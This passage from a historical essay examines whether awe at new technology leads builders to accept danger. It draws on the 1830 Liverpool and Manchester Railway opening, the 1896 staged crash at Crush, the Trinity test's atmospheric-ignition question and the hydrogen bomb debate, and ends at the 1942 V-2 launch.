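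### From two minutes of video to years of work

These experiments provide the least evidence on whether awe lowers a person's estimate of danger. Participants stated prices, preferences and intentions, but none of the researchers seems to have asked them to estimate the chance of a disaster before and after feeling awe. The idea that awe makes a machine look safer therefore still rests on the affect heuristic and on Kant.

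These experiments offer little support for the idea that awe makes human losses seem smaller. People in awe tend to feel small, but no experiment found that they then cared less about other people's lives in general. Where awe changed how they treated others, it mostly made them kinder, although some of those results have failed to replicate. The exception is Villar's students, who gave up one life to save everyone else's.

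The two remaining routes are a larger perceived gain and greater comfort with unknown odds, and both may depend on the kind of awe. A person who feels part of something great may find the work more valuable and its uncertainties easier to accept, while a person who feels tiny may want more certainty. Neither route deserves much weight until someone replicates it in a large sample, but these are the ones worth looking for in the behaviour of people who build AI.

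Builders might also respond more strongly than any of these volunteers, because seeing a machine work for the first time, after years of trying, presumably inspires more awe than a clip of Yosemite. Graziosi and colleagues compare brief videos to "micro" doses of a drug, and suggest that only a "macro" dose, such as a religious ritual or a psychedelic experience, may change how people think and act. In their data, people who reported more awe tended to score higher on several outcomes, but this could just as well reflect existing differences between people.

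The object of the awe also matters. In nearly all these experiments, people felt awe at one thing, such as a nebula, and then made a decision about another, such as a jar of balls, so the feeling had to carry over. A builder is in awe of the same machine whose danger is being judged, so the feeling can affect that judgement directly, and each day's work can renew it.

Time could also weaken the effect. Builders have hundreds of chances to calm down, ask a colleague or reconsider in the morning, while a person who bids on a jar two minutes after a film has none. Years on a project also bring promotions, friendships and sunk effort, any of which could keep someone at work after the awe has gone. Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend five years building a rocket, so evidence about longer exposure has to come from what particular builders wrote and said, and when.

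## Early railways: the 1830 opening and a staged collision in 1896

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. It was the first railway to connect two large towns by steam locomotive, and the most expensive engineering project Britain had yet undertaken. Passengers wrote down how they felt about it, and newspapers and a coroner recorded what its engineers and directors did, so we can compare the two.

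### Fanny Kemble's ride

Three weeks before the opening, George Stephenson, who designed and built the line, took sixteen people on a trial run. He seated the actress Fanny Kemble, then twenty, beside him on the engine, and she described the trip to a friend the next day. They travelled between rock walls about sixty feet high and crossed a swamp, where she saw the water trembling on either side of the track. They stopped at a viaduct that she called "lovely and wonderful beyond all words".

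Later Stephenson ran the engine at its top speed, 35 miles an hour. Kemble stood up with her bonnet off and closed her eyes against the wind. She found the sensation strange, but wrote that she had "a perfect sense of security, and not the slightest fear". Kant thought the sublime requires this sense of security, though Kemble had little reason for it except her trust in Stephenson. The Science and Industry Museum identifies the engine as the Rocket, which had no brakes and fatally struck a man soon afterwards.

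Kemble's awe was mostly for the speed and the earthworks. She found the engine small and endearing, a "snorting little animal" she felt inclined to pat. She easily understood Stephenson's explanation of how it worked. Understanding it apparently didn't dull her delight, which is slight evidence against Burke's view that knowledge weakens the sublime. She also transferred much of her wonder to Stephenson, as Nye would expect, and told her friend that she was "most horribly in love" with him.

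The builders left less evidence of awe. Kemble recalled that Stephenson talked about his hopes, fears and disappointments, and about his scorn for the members of Parliament who had doubted that he could lay a railway across the swamp. *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes* brings him closer to awe, describing him as "greatly impressed with the vast possibilities" of railway travel. In the book's story of an earlier procession, a horseman with a flag rode in front of an engine that people expected to go at four to six miles an hour. Wanting to try its speed, Stephenson ordered the rider out of the way and sped up to twelve and then fifteen miles an hour. If the rider was there as a precaution, Stephenson abandoned it, but curiosity and showmanship explain that at least as well as awe does.

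Kemble credited the Liverpool merchants who financed the line with imagination, but also wrote that "a great vision of immense gain" had helped them to believe in it. By her account, the railway cost £830,000 and was worth double that before it opened.

### The death of William Huskisson

The directors prepared for the opening with some care. Before they chose a date, a locomotive pulled two passenger carriages and seven loaded coal wagons for 29 miles without trouble. They planned a system of warning flags. They put the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, on the southern track and the other seven trains on the northern one, though they did this more to spare him delays than for safety.

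They also gave passengers a leaflet about the stop at Parkside, roughly halfway, where the engines would take on water. It asked people to look at the water apparatus "from the carriages", because an approaching train would confuse anyone unused to walking on a railway, who would find it almost impossible to tell which line it was on. The organisers had therefore foreseen quite precisely the accident that followed. They also had reason to know that trains could kill, since at least two people had died on the line before it opened.

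About 13 miles out of Liverpool, one engine came off the rails and the train behind ran into it. Nobody reported an injury, so the crew put the engine back on the track and the procession continued. At Parkside, about fifty men climbed down from the duke's train to stretch their legs, although the railway's engineers had asked them not to.

One of them was William Huskisson, the member of Parliament for Liverpool and a former cabinet minister. He had fallen out with Wellington two years earlier, and a colleague suggested this was a good moment to make peace. Huskisson walked along the track to the duke's carriage and shook his hand, and then people shouted that an engine was coming.

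The Rocket was approaching on the northern track. Most of the men got out of the way, but Huskisson and two others were still there when it was 80 feet off. The driver, Joseph Locke, could slow it only by throwing it into reverse, which took ten seconds to engage. Even at ten miles an hour, the engine would have covered 80 feet in less than six seconds.

Stephenson had set the two tracks close together, partly to save land, leaving barely enough room for a person to stand between two trains. The duke's carriage had no fixed steps. Huskisson twice started across the northern track and turned back, then grabbed the carriage door, which swung out in front of the Rocket. The engine hit the door, Huskisson fell, and a wheel crushed his leg. He died that evening.

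Some of the fifty may have ignored the leaflet because they felt as safe as Kemble had, but they had also been sitting for almost an hour, and Huskisson had a political errand. He was weak from a recent illness, and a witness told the inquest that an operation had left one of his legs numb.

Inexperience probably best explains what the engineers did. Nobody had run a procession like this before, with eight trains and hundreds of guests. The engineers relied on a printed request, whereas a later railwayman would have held the northern trains until everyone was back on board. At the inquest the next day, no witness remembered seeing a warning flag. The jury nevertheless returned a verdict of accidental death and cleared the directors and engineers of all blame.

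### Why the trains went on to Manchester

After the accident, Wellington and the home secretary, Robert Peel, wanted to return to Liverpool out of respect for Huskisson. The railway's staff wanted to continue, arguing that the railway was not at fault and should be allowed to prove that it worked, and that a large crowd was waiting in Manchester. Joseph Sandars, one of the railway's founders, feared that rumour would make the accident sound worse than it was. The party went on after riders from Manchester reported that the crowd was restless and that the authorities expected a riot if Wellington did not appear.

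Going on to Manchester was less cautious than turning back. Parkside is 17 miles from Liverpool, while going on meant travelling about 18 miles to Manchester, where there was an angry crowd, and then 35 miles back, three times as far in all.

Awe is a poor explanation for the decision to finish the journey because by then it had largely gone. A passenger wrote in *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* that "the buoyant exhilaration of the morning was past" and that the procession looked like a funeral. The staff had a commercial reason to continue, and the politicians feared disorder. The crowd was not simply awestruck either, since many people in Manchester had come to jeer at Wellington's politics, and some threw vegetables at his carriage. They stood so thickly on the rails that the trains had to push them aside. On the way home in the dark, the driver of the leading engine held up a burning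 rope because nobody had fitted lamps.

Stephenson seems to have felt pride more than awe. He had driven the injured Huskisson towards Manchester at almost 40 miles an hour, and when he met the rest of the party he boasted of a speed record. He also told them, wrongly, that surgeons had successfully amputated Huskisson's leg, so he may have thought the worst was over.

The railway began regular service the following afternoon and carried 6,104 passengers in its first week. Many people had first learned from reports of Huskisson's death that fast, cheap travel was possible.

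Huskisson had promoted the line and persuaded the owner of a rival canal to invest in it. His widow found in his pocket a speech he had meant to give that day. In it he called the railway a "great experiment", but he defended it on commercial grounds. He wrote that the "principle of a Railway is that of commerce itself" and that British manufacturers had to save time and money to compete with foreigners.

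### The collision at Crush, Texas

On 15 September 1896, exactly 66 years after the opening, an American railway company deliberately crashed two locomotives in front of about 40,000 people. Allen (2021) writes in *Crash at Crush killed 3 in 1896 Texas publicity stunt* that railroads were by then "no longer a modern marvel" and that reports of wrecks had dampened the public's enthusiasm.

William Crush, a passenger agent for the Missouri, Kansas and Texas Railway, known as the Katy, thought a staged wreck could bring in customers. Wiles (2013) relates in *Monster Wreck* that Crush had seen crowds gather at real accidents and kept pressing the company's managers until they agreed. Admission would be free, but the Katy would earn money from train fares and hoped to gain publicity. The depression of 1893 had driven a quarter of American railroad companies to file for bankruptcy, according to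 Smithsonian magazine's *A Train Company Crashed Two Trains. You Will Believe What Happened Next*.

The main danger was the boilers. A locomotive boiler holds pressurized water far above its normal boiling point, and if the shell tears open, much of that water turns to steam at once. When Crush asked the company's engineers whether the collision would be safe, they said the boilers were built to resist rupture and were unlikely to explode even in a very fast crash. Smithsonian magazine reports that one engineer disagreed and the company overruled him. The master mechanic, whom Allen names as McElvary, assured everyone that the boilers would hold at the planned speed.

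The crews ran the engines up and down the track to find out where they would meet. This helped the company place the grandstand, but it could not show what would happen to the boilers in the crash. A similar collision in Ohio may also have reassured the mechanics. One newspaper's brief report of it mentioned only one injury, to a man struck by a flying bolt.

The Katy did take precautions. It laid a separate track so a runaway engine could not reach the main line, and chained the wagons together so they would not scatter. It kept the public 200 yards back and let the press stand at 100. But the managers had expected 25,000 people at most, and the larger crowd resisted when the police tried to move it to the agreed distance. This helped delay the show by an hour.

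The trains met at 45 to 50 miles an hour, and both boilers exploded. The Katy had thought 200 yards was a safe distance, but a length of timber killed a woman more than twice as far away, at nearly a quarter of a mile, according to D Magazine. Allen writes that a driving wheel flew more than 2,500 feet, over four times the supposedly safe distance, and landed in the crowd. The 200-yard limit suited the accident the mechanics expected, but gave little protection if the boilers exploded.

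Accounts of the casualties differ. The Texas Historical Commission's marker (1976) lists two dead and many injured, while Allen counts three dead and six injured. D Magazine names three people who died, so three is the more likely figure. Texas Co-op Power puts the injured at several dozen, including people scalded by steam. The injury counts may differ partly because only some include minor burns, such as those of spectators who scorched their fingers picking up souvenirs.

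Joseph Foit, who was nine and lived on the farm beside the track, was "curious, excited and frightened all at once" before the crash, according to his granddaughter Cloud's retelling in *Crash at Crush*. The spectators who rushed for souvenirs resemble the crowd Burke imagined hurrying to see London in ruins.

Nothing suggests that the managers shared this excitement. The Katy was replacing its old engines with ones nearly twice as heavy and had no further use for the two it destroyed, so there is little sign of reverence for them. But the managers knew that other people would pay to be thrilled, so the audience's excitement raised the managers' G in the decision rule through ticket sales, even if the managers felt no awe themselves.

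The mechanics who trusted the boilers misjudged the danger rather than knowingly accepting it. Long familiarity with boilers could easily have made them overconfident. The managers are harder to excuse, because they could have removed the danger by cancelling the show. They had also been warned, as NASA's managers were before the Challenger launch in 1986. But most of their experts had told them it was safe, and the managers may simply have believed them. Commercial motives and overconfidence are enough to explain why they went ahead.

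The Katy fired Crush, then rehired him when it saw how much publicity he had won. Allen writes that Texas banned staged wrecks, but other railroads kept holding them for years.

### Fear and inspection

Wonder at the railways often went together with fear. If awe generally made people tolerate danger, the public should have grown less wary of railways as it came to marvel at them. Before the opening in 1830, the company had to win over sceptical people in Liverpool, who lived above the first tunnel dug under a large built-up area, so it whitewashed and lit the tunnel, hired a band, and charged visitors a shilling to walk through. At the staged collision at Crush in 1896, one Confederate veteran found the explosion more frightening than Pickett's Charge at Gettysburg. The man who had come to film the crash for Thomas Edison said he would take part in no more such "harebrained undertakings".

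People rode the trains despite their fear, but as the network grew and accidents became more frequent, Parliament began to supervise the railway companies. Under the Railway Regulation Act of August 1840, a company had to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, before opening a line, and the board appointed inspectors. One of their first investigations was into an accident at Howden in Yorkshire, where a heavy iron casting fell from a wagon and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five passengers. The chief inspector, Sir Frederick Smith, found that the railway had not tied the casting down securely.

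The Howden accident cannot have prompted the Act, which became law only three days later. The link between accident and law is clearer in 1889. After a rail disaster at Armagh, Parliament let the board require passenger railways to adopt block signalling, which keeps a second train out of a stretch of track until the first has left it.

This history is evidence against the idea that awe makes a whole society careless. It is weaker evidence about builders, because the same machines could have made engineers bold and legislators nervous. Regulation was also slow. In the ten years after 1830, companies built 1,775 miles of railway in Britain, about fifty times the length of the Liverpool and Manchester line, and inspection began only at the end of that decade.

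### Accidents that leave survivors

Railways are a limited guide to catastrophic risk because even a terrible railway accident kills only some of the people affected. A jury could examine Huskisson's death, and inspectors could trace the derailment at Howden to a badly tied load. Stephenson and the directors could reasonably expect to correct their mistakes on the next train or the next line. Accepting that kind of danger does not show that someone would also accept one that could kill everybody.

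People were sometimes slow to learn from accidents. In 1815 the boiler of an experimental locomotive exploded in County Durham and killed at least thirteen people. Eighty-one years later, after generations of engineers had worked with boilers, the Katy's mechanics still misjudged the danger of one. If a technology could cause a catastrophe on its first failure, its builders would have to judge the danger correctly without a record of smaller disasters to learn from.

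## Nuclear weapons: the Trinity test and the hydrogen bomb

Three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists designing the bomb had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They left dated calculations, letters and testimony, so we can often tell whether they felt awe before or after they decided to continue.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb also joins light nuclei, a process called fusion, which needs enormous temperatures. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. But if a bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea.

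Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere with the theorists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered at Berkeley in July 1942. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take the question to Arthur Compton, his superior on the project. Nautilus quotes Compton's later view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, checked Teller's assumptions and objected that the air would lose heat much too quickly to keep burning. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) explains that Teller's first estimates were very rough. More realistic figures that summer suggested that the atmosphere would not ignite.

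Bethe's objection depends on how fast the air heats and cools. Nuclei must touch to fuse, but their positive charges repel, so they have to collide very hard. A bomb heats the nearby air, the nitrogen nuclei move faster, and a few of them may fuse and release energy. The fire goes out unless this energy heats the surrounding air faster than the air cools, in which case the next layer ignites and the fire could spread around the world.

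The energy that fusion releases each second in a cubic centimetre of air is

gain = ½ × n² × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in that volume and Q is the energy from one fusion. ⟨σv⟩ is the relative speed of two nuclei multiplied by the target area they present to each other, averaged over all pairs. The factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice.

The main energy loss comes from electrons, which at these temperatures have broken loose from their atoms and give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Each emission requires an electron to meet a nucleus, so the loss also grows with n². Density therefore cancels out of the comparison, which depends on temperature.

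Konopinski and Teller wrote an unpublished report on the question in 1943. The fullest surviving version is a Los Alamos report they wrote with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. Their calculations deliberately overestimated the danger. In the most extreme case, they ignored the repulsion between nuclei and assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The air still lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

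The margin troubled them. Their safety factor, the energy the air would radiate divided by the energy fusion would supply, fell to about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a smaller region before heating it. Even if all the energy went into the air, heating that much of it would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material. The three physicists thought at most 1% of the energy would go into the air. The first test bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. A larger fireball would also cool faster, because radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy.

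They still ended by mentioning a remote chance that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

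### Compton's "three in a million"

In a popular version of this story, Compton approved the bomb because the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The number comes from an interview he gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, seventeen years after Oppenheimer's visit. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been higher than three in a million, and calculation put them slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

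This is poor evidence that anyone calculated such odds. Compton told the same story in a 1956 memoir without giving a probability, writing that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. No known wartime document contains the figure. It could not have come from the 1946 report either, because a safety factor compares two rates of energy. To turn it into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that the physicists had got those rates badly wrong. The physicist H.C. Dudley revived the number in 1975, and Horgan quotes Bethe's reply, that there had been "no chance whatever", in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

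Bethe had been a little more cautious earlier. According to Time, he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing for a hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

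If Compton had really accepted odds of three in a million, the expected loss would have been about 6,900 deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting future generations. At one chance in three million, it would have been about 770. A person could accept either risk to win a war against Hitler without being indifferent to human life.

But the physicists seem to have believed the danger was practically zero, in which case going ahead took no unusual tolerance of risk. They could be criticised for trusting their calculations too much. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, complained in 1946 that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Weapons physicists did make serious mistakes. The hydrogen bomb in the Bravo test of 1954 exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million,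 according to a caption to a reprint of Bethe's 1950 article, *1950*. Its designers had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the fuel would contribute little. The margin against igniting the air was far larger than that error, but the physicists of 1945 had only their own calculations to show this.

Awe does not seem to have lowered anyone's estimate of this danger. Teller, who was the most captivated by fusion, raised the alarm, and Bethe responded with calculations.

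### Awe at Trinity

The physicists tested the first atomic bomb, under the code name Trinity, in the New Mexico desert at 5:29:45 a.m. on 16 July 1945. According to the American Institute of Physics, the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, had been preparing since about March 1944 and had a site by that September. The decision to set off the bomb came before anyone saw it explode, so what people felt at the sight cannot have caused that decision.

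Many of the Trinity witnesses plainly felt awe. Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, who watched from a shelter with Oppenheimer, called the effects "magnificent, beautiful, stupendous and terrifying" (quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). In a longer extract from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he describes a roar that "warned of doomsday" and made the witnesses feel like "puny things" who had blasphemed by tampering with the powers of God. His description almost exactly matches psychologists' definition of threat-based awe. But Farrell was writing for the secretary of war and had good reason to make the test sound momentous.

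Bainbridge called the explosion "a foul and awesome display", and afterwards told Oppenheimer, "Now we are all sons of bitches". According to *The Trinity Test*, a government history, the physicist Isidor Rabi felt a chill once the first euphoria had passed. He later explained that he had thought of his wooden house in Cambridge, his laboratory in New York and the millions of people living around them. His awe, if that is the word, made him think about what other people stood to lose, which would have made L larger in the decision rule.

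James Conant, the president of Harvard, was stunned by how long the light lasted. He immediately thought that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility that people had been joking about a few minutes earlier but that he evidently had not dismissed completely.

Other physicists described the explosion almost as they would any experiment. In *Eyewitness Accounts of the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, Morrison (1945) describes lying on a bank with a stopwatch and divides what he saw into three stages. Serber, in the same collection, recorded colours, durations and the apparent size of the glow. Fermi dropped slips of paper into the blast wave to estimate its strength. They may have felt more than they wrote, since the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, had asked for many of these accounts and a physicist would naturally answer with measurements.

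People can also be in awe of something they have only imagined. The journalist William Laurence, whom the project hired to write its official story, recalled in *The Hell Bomb* that the atmosphere of Los Alamos before the test gave one a sense of "being in the presence of the supernatural". Oppenheimer chose the name Trinity, and later connected it with religious poems by John Donne. But according to *The Trinity Test*, most people at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion only about a quarter as large as the actual one, which equalled 21,000 tons of TNT. In Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had led the work on the bomb's conventional explosives, recalls being "rather convinced that the physicists exaggerated". Awe in anticipation may have moved Oppenheimer, but it is unlikely to have motivated people who expected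 a much smaller explosion.

Awe at Trinity could still have affected later decisions, and one panel's advice before and after the test allows a rough comparison. In June 1945, four physicists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, advised the government to develop a hydrogen bomb after the war. By the end of September, they advised against it. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that such a weapon would cause.

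If awe had made them readier to accept catastrophe, they should have moved the other way. But Trinity, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan's surrender had all happened in between, and the bombings had shown what the weapon did to people. Compton had not watched the test but changed his mind along with the others, so seeing the explosion was probably not decisive.

### Those who drew back

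Galison and Bernstein conclude that almost no scientist challenged the making of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, is the well-known exception. He had joined because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he left the project.

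In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat didn't mention reverence for the weapon, though he was writing forty years later and clearly had his own view of the matter.

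Leo Szilard helped start the American project in 1939, also from fear of a German bomb. In July 1945, he and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. The final version is dated 17 July, the day after Trinity, but Szilard had been circulating a draft since the beginning of the month. He, like Rotblat, objected before the first atomic explosion.

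Teller declined to support the petition. He wrote to Szilard that the things they were working on were so terrible that no protest would save their souls, and that he had worked on them "because the problems interested me". He would not claim to have been doing his duty. He had little to gain by denying a respectable motive to a friend who disapproved, so the letter is fairly good evidence that intellectual interest kept him at work. It also shows that he understood beforehand how terrible the weapon was, and continued for a reason that does not require awe.

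The war explains why most of the others took part. To someone who believed that Germany was ahead, refusing to work on the bomb would not have made the world safer and might have made it much worse. Rotblat left when he stopped believing this. His colleagues had less reason to stay after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but nearly all of them did. By then the test was ten weeks away, the war with Japan continued, and they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

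### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Scientists who turned against the hydrogen bomb in 1945 later came to support it. By early 1947, with talks on international control of atomic energy failing, Fermi was urging work on it again, and Compton changed his mind within a year or so. Galison and Bernstein trace several such reversals and connect them mainly with US-Soviet relations. The bomb was as vast and mysterious in 1947 as in 1945, so awe can't easily explain why the same people opposed it and then supported it.

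In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Lawrence, Teller and the physicist Luis Alvarez called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. At least four of them (Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Rabi) had been at Trinity.

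The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its members pointed out that only a full test could establish whether a design worked, and that the bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. But they also gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years, so they did not oppose the bomb on the grounds that it was impossible.

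The committee members were alarmed that the weapon's power had no natural upper limit, since adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make a larger explosion. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. They compared its effects to "very great natural catastrophes" and called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

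In Kant's terms, the advisers were contemplating a might that left them no secure position, and they recoiled. Their alarm fits the idea that threat-based awe makes people cautious, but they also had other reasons. They doubted that an American bomb would deter a Soviet one, and they thought the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. According to Galison and Bernstein, the engineer Hartley Rowe said during the meeting, "We built one Frankenstein". The industrial physicist Oliver Buckley saw no moral difference between one bomb and another many times as powerful, though he signed with the majority.

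Supporters mostly argued from fear of the Soviet Union. Lawrence and Alvarez told a senator that the Russians might already be ahead. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes a witness whose "overpowering reason" was the prospect of waking one day to pictures of such an explosion off Siberia. Some supporters were also enthusiastic about the weapon itself. The commission's chairman complained in his diary that Lawrence and Alvarez were "drooling over" it, and Fermi had said in 1947 that the project needed someone of Teller's ability with "a high degree of pessimism". In 1946 Teller had helped to write a report that judged the existing design likely to work. It didn't work, so his enthusiasm may well have biased his technical judgement, though he could have been too optimistic about building the bomb without revering it.

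Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead.

### "Technically sweet"

The original design failed because the deuterium would lose heat to radiation before enough of it could fuse. The atmosphere is safe from ignition for much the same reason. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Nuclei packed together collide more often, so the fuel can release its energy before it cools or flies apart. Teller realised that radiation from the atomic bomb could compress the fuel better than the blast. The Americans tested a device based on this design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Its explosion equalled about 10 million tons of TNT.

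Oppenheimer, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, supported the new design. He explained why in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. In the best-known sentence of his testimony, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success (Polenberg, ed., *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He added that it had been that way with the atomic bomb. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton later echoed the remark.

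Oppenheimer said this when asked whether the 1949 advice would have been different if the committee had known what it learned by early 1951. He thought it would. Without that context, the sentence sounds like a confession that scientists can't resist an elegant machine. Three days later the chairman of the hearing asked whether his concern about the weapon had grown as it became more practical. Oppenheimer said his feeling about developing it had changed in the opposite direction. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue against wanting it at all. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane question of what to do with the bomb.

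Awe is the least plausible explanation for Oppenheimer's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. Between 1949 and 1951 the bomb became easier to understand, but its expected power did not increase. If awe had drawn him to it, it should have done so at least as strongly in 1949, when he wrote that nobody should ever build it.

Delight in a solution fits Oppenheimer's word "sweet" and the timing, but a changed view of feasibility fits the timing equally well. He testified that with the later technical knowledge the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going "full steam". His argument was that, because of competition, American restraint would have prevented little.

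Both changes happened at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An ugly design that was certain to work, for example, would have helped separate them. Oppenheimer's remark that one "could not argue" with sweetness suggests that elegance had some influence of its own, because a person can still say no to a design that is merely feasible.

There are reasons to distrust Oppenheimer's testimony. His accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and it helped him to present his opposition as a judgement about a bad design. Yet he also testified that the committee's objection in 1949 was that "we did not like the weapon", not that it couldn't be made. Time reported that under cross-examination he conceded that the statement he signed had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. He had also been inconsistent before the meeting. On 21 October 1949, nine days before he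 signed the statement, he wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

Oppenheimer's choice had also changed by 1951. The president had decided to build the hydrogen bomb, and American soldiers were fighting in Korea. As chairman of an advisory committee, Oppenheimer could help or resign, but he could no longer expect to stop the work. He testified that the committee's later reports on the bomb never again mentioned the moral and political issues it had raised in 1949. The design's technical sweetness may explain his enthusiasm better than it explains the decision to build the bomb.

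### The glitter of nuclear weapons

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the attraction more directly in the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself and that it was irresistible to a scientist. Having the energy that fuels the stars in one's hands and making it do one's bidding, he said, gave people "an illusion of illimitable power". He held this "technical arrogance" partly responsible for all our troubles.

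Galison and Bernstein describe something similar among physicists in 1945, many of whom were "entranced" by the prospect of making on earth a reaction that had existed only in the stars. Stars and mountains of rock are vast enough to inspire awe, but the person Dyson describes feels enlarged by them. This feeling is closer to the swelling and triumph Burke described than to the small self, and could reasonably be called pride.

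Dyson's career offers some support for the hypothesis. In the late 1950s he worked on Project Orion, a plan to drive a spaceship by exploding atomic bombs behind it, and in 1960 he argued in print against a ban on nuclear tests. He later regretted the article and supported the partial test ban of 1963. Dyson apparently felt the glitter before he made his decision, and he thought that it had misled people. But Orion could not fly without nuclear explosions, so he also had an ordinary reason to want tests kept legal. The film came two decades later, when he had become a critic of nuclear weapons.

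In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, and interviewed working weapons designers from the laboratory there. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had expected the designers to be troubled by the weapons they built, but found that most were not. They included liberals as well as conservatives, and many went to church. They generally believed that their weapons prevented war by deterring the Soviet Union, and therefore that careful people ought to build them. They had often come to Livermore for interesting physics, good equipment and steady funding.

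Nuclear weapons designers spent months or years preparing a test, and taking part in one made a newcomer a full member of the group. Gusterson compares the tests to rituals that relieve anxiety. Each success let the scientists experience the bomb as something people could predict and control, which strengthened their confidence that deterrence would work too.

The intense experience of taking part in nuclear tests could plausibly lower a designer's estimate of danger, and it lasts much longer than a two-minute video. Yet a test that goes as planned in Nevada is almost no evidence about whether two governments will avoid a nuclear war. The process is also hard to call awe, because Gusterson emphasises a feeling of mastery, and designers could gain the same confidence by getting used to repeated success. Gusterson also had no comparison group of designers who had never taken part in a test.

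By then the Americans had been testing only underground for more than two decades, so younger designers had never seen a fireball. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, had watched the 1952 hydrogen explosion from at least 20 miles away and found it "really quite a terrifying experience", because the heat kept coming. He later proposed making world leaders watch such an explosion regularly, which he thought would speed up arms control. He stayed in weapons work despite the terror and became director of Los Alamos in 1970.

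## Rocketry: Peenemünde and the Challenger launch

Some of the engineers who built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany had dreamed of space travel before they took money from the army, so wonder could have influenced what they agreed to do. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had already seen 24 shuttle flights return safely, so habit is more likely than wonder to have influenced their decision.

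### The flight of 3 October 1942

Peenemünde was the German army's secret rocket centre on the Baltic coast. On 3 October 1942 its engineers launched an A-4, the missile that the propaganda ministry later named the V-2. After two failed launches that summer, this one flew 190 kilometres and reached an altitude of almost 85 kilometres, about twice as high as any earlier human-made object. Time's *Reach for the Stars* describes the staff dancing and weeping for joy. That evening Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme, called the day the "first of a new era in transportation, that of space travel". In his next sentence, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Walter Dornberger*, he said that while the war lasted, their most urgent task could only be "the rapid perfection of the rocket as a weapon".

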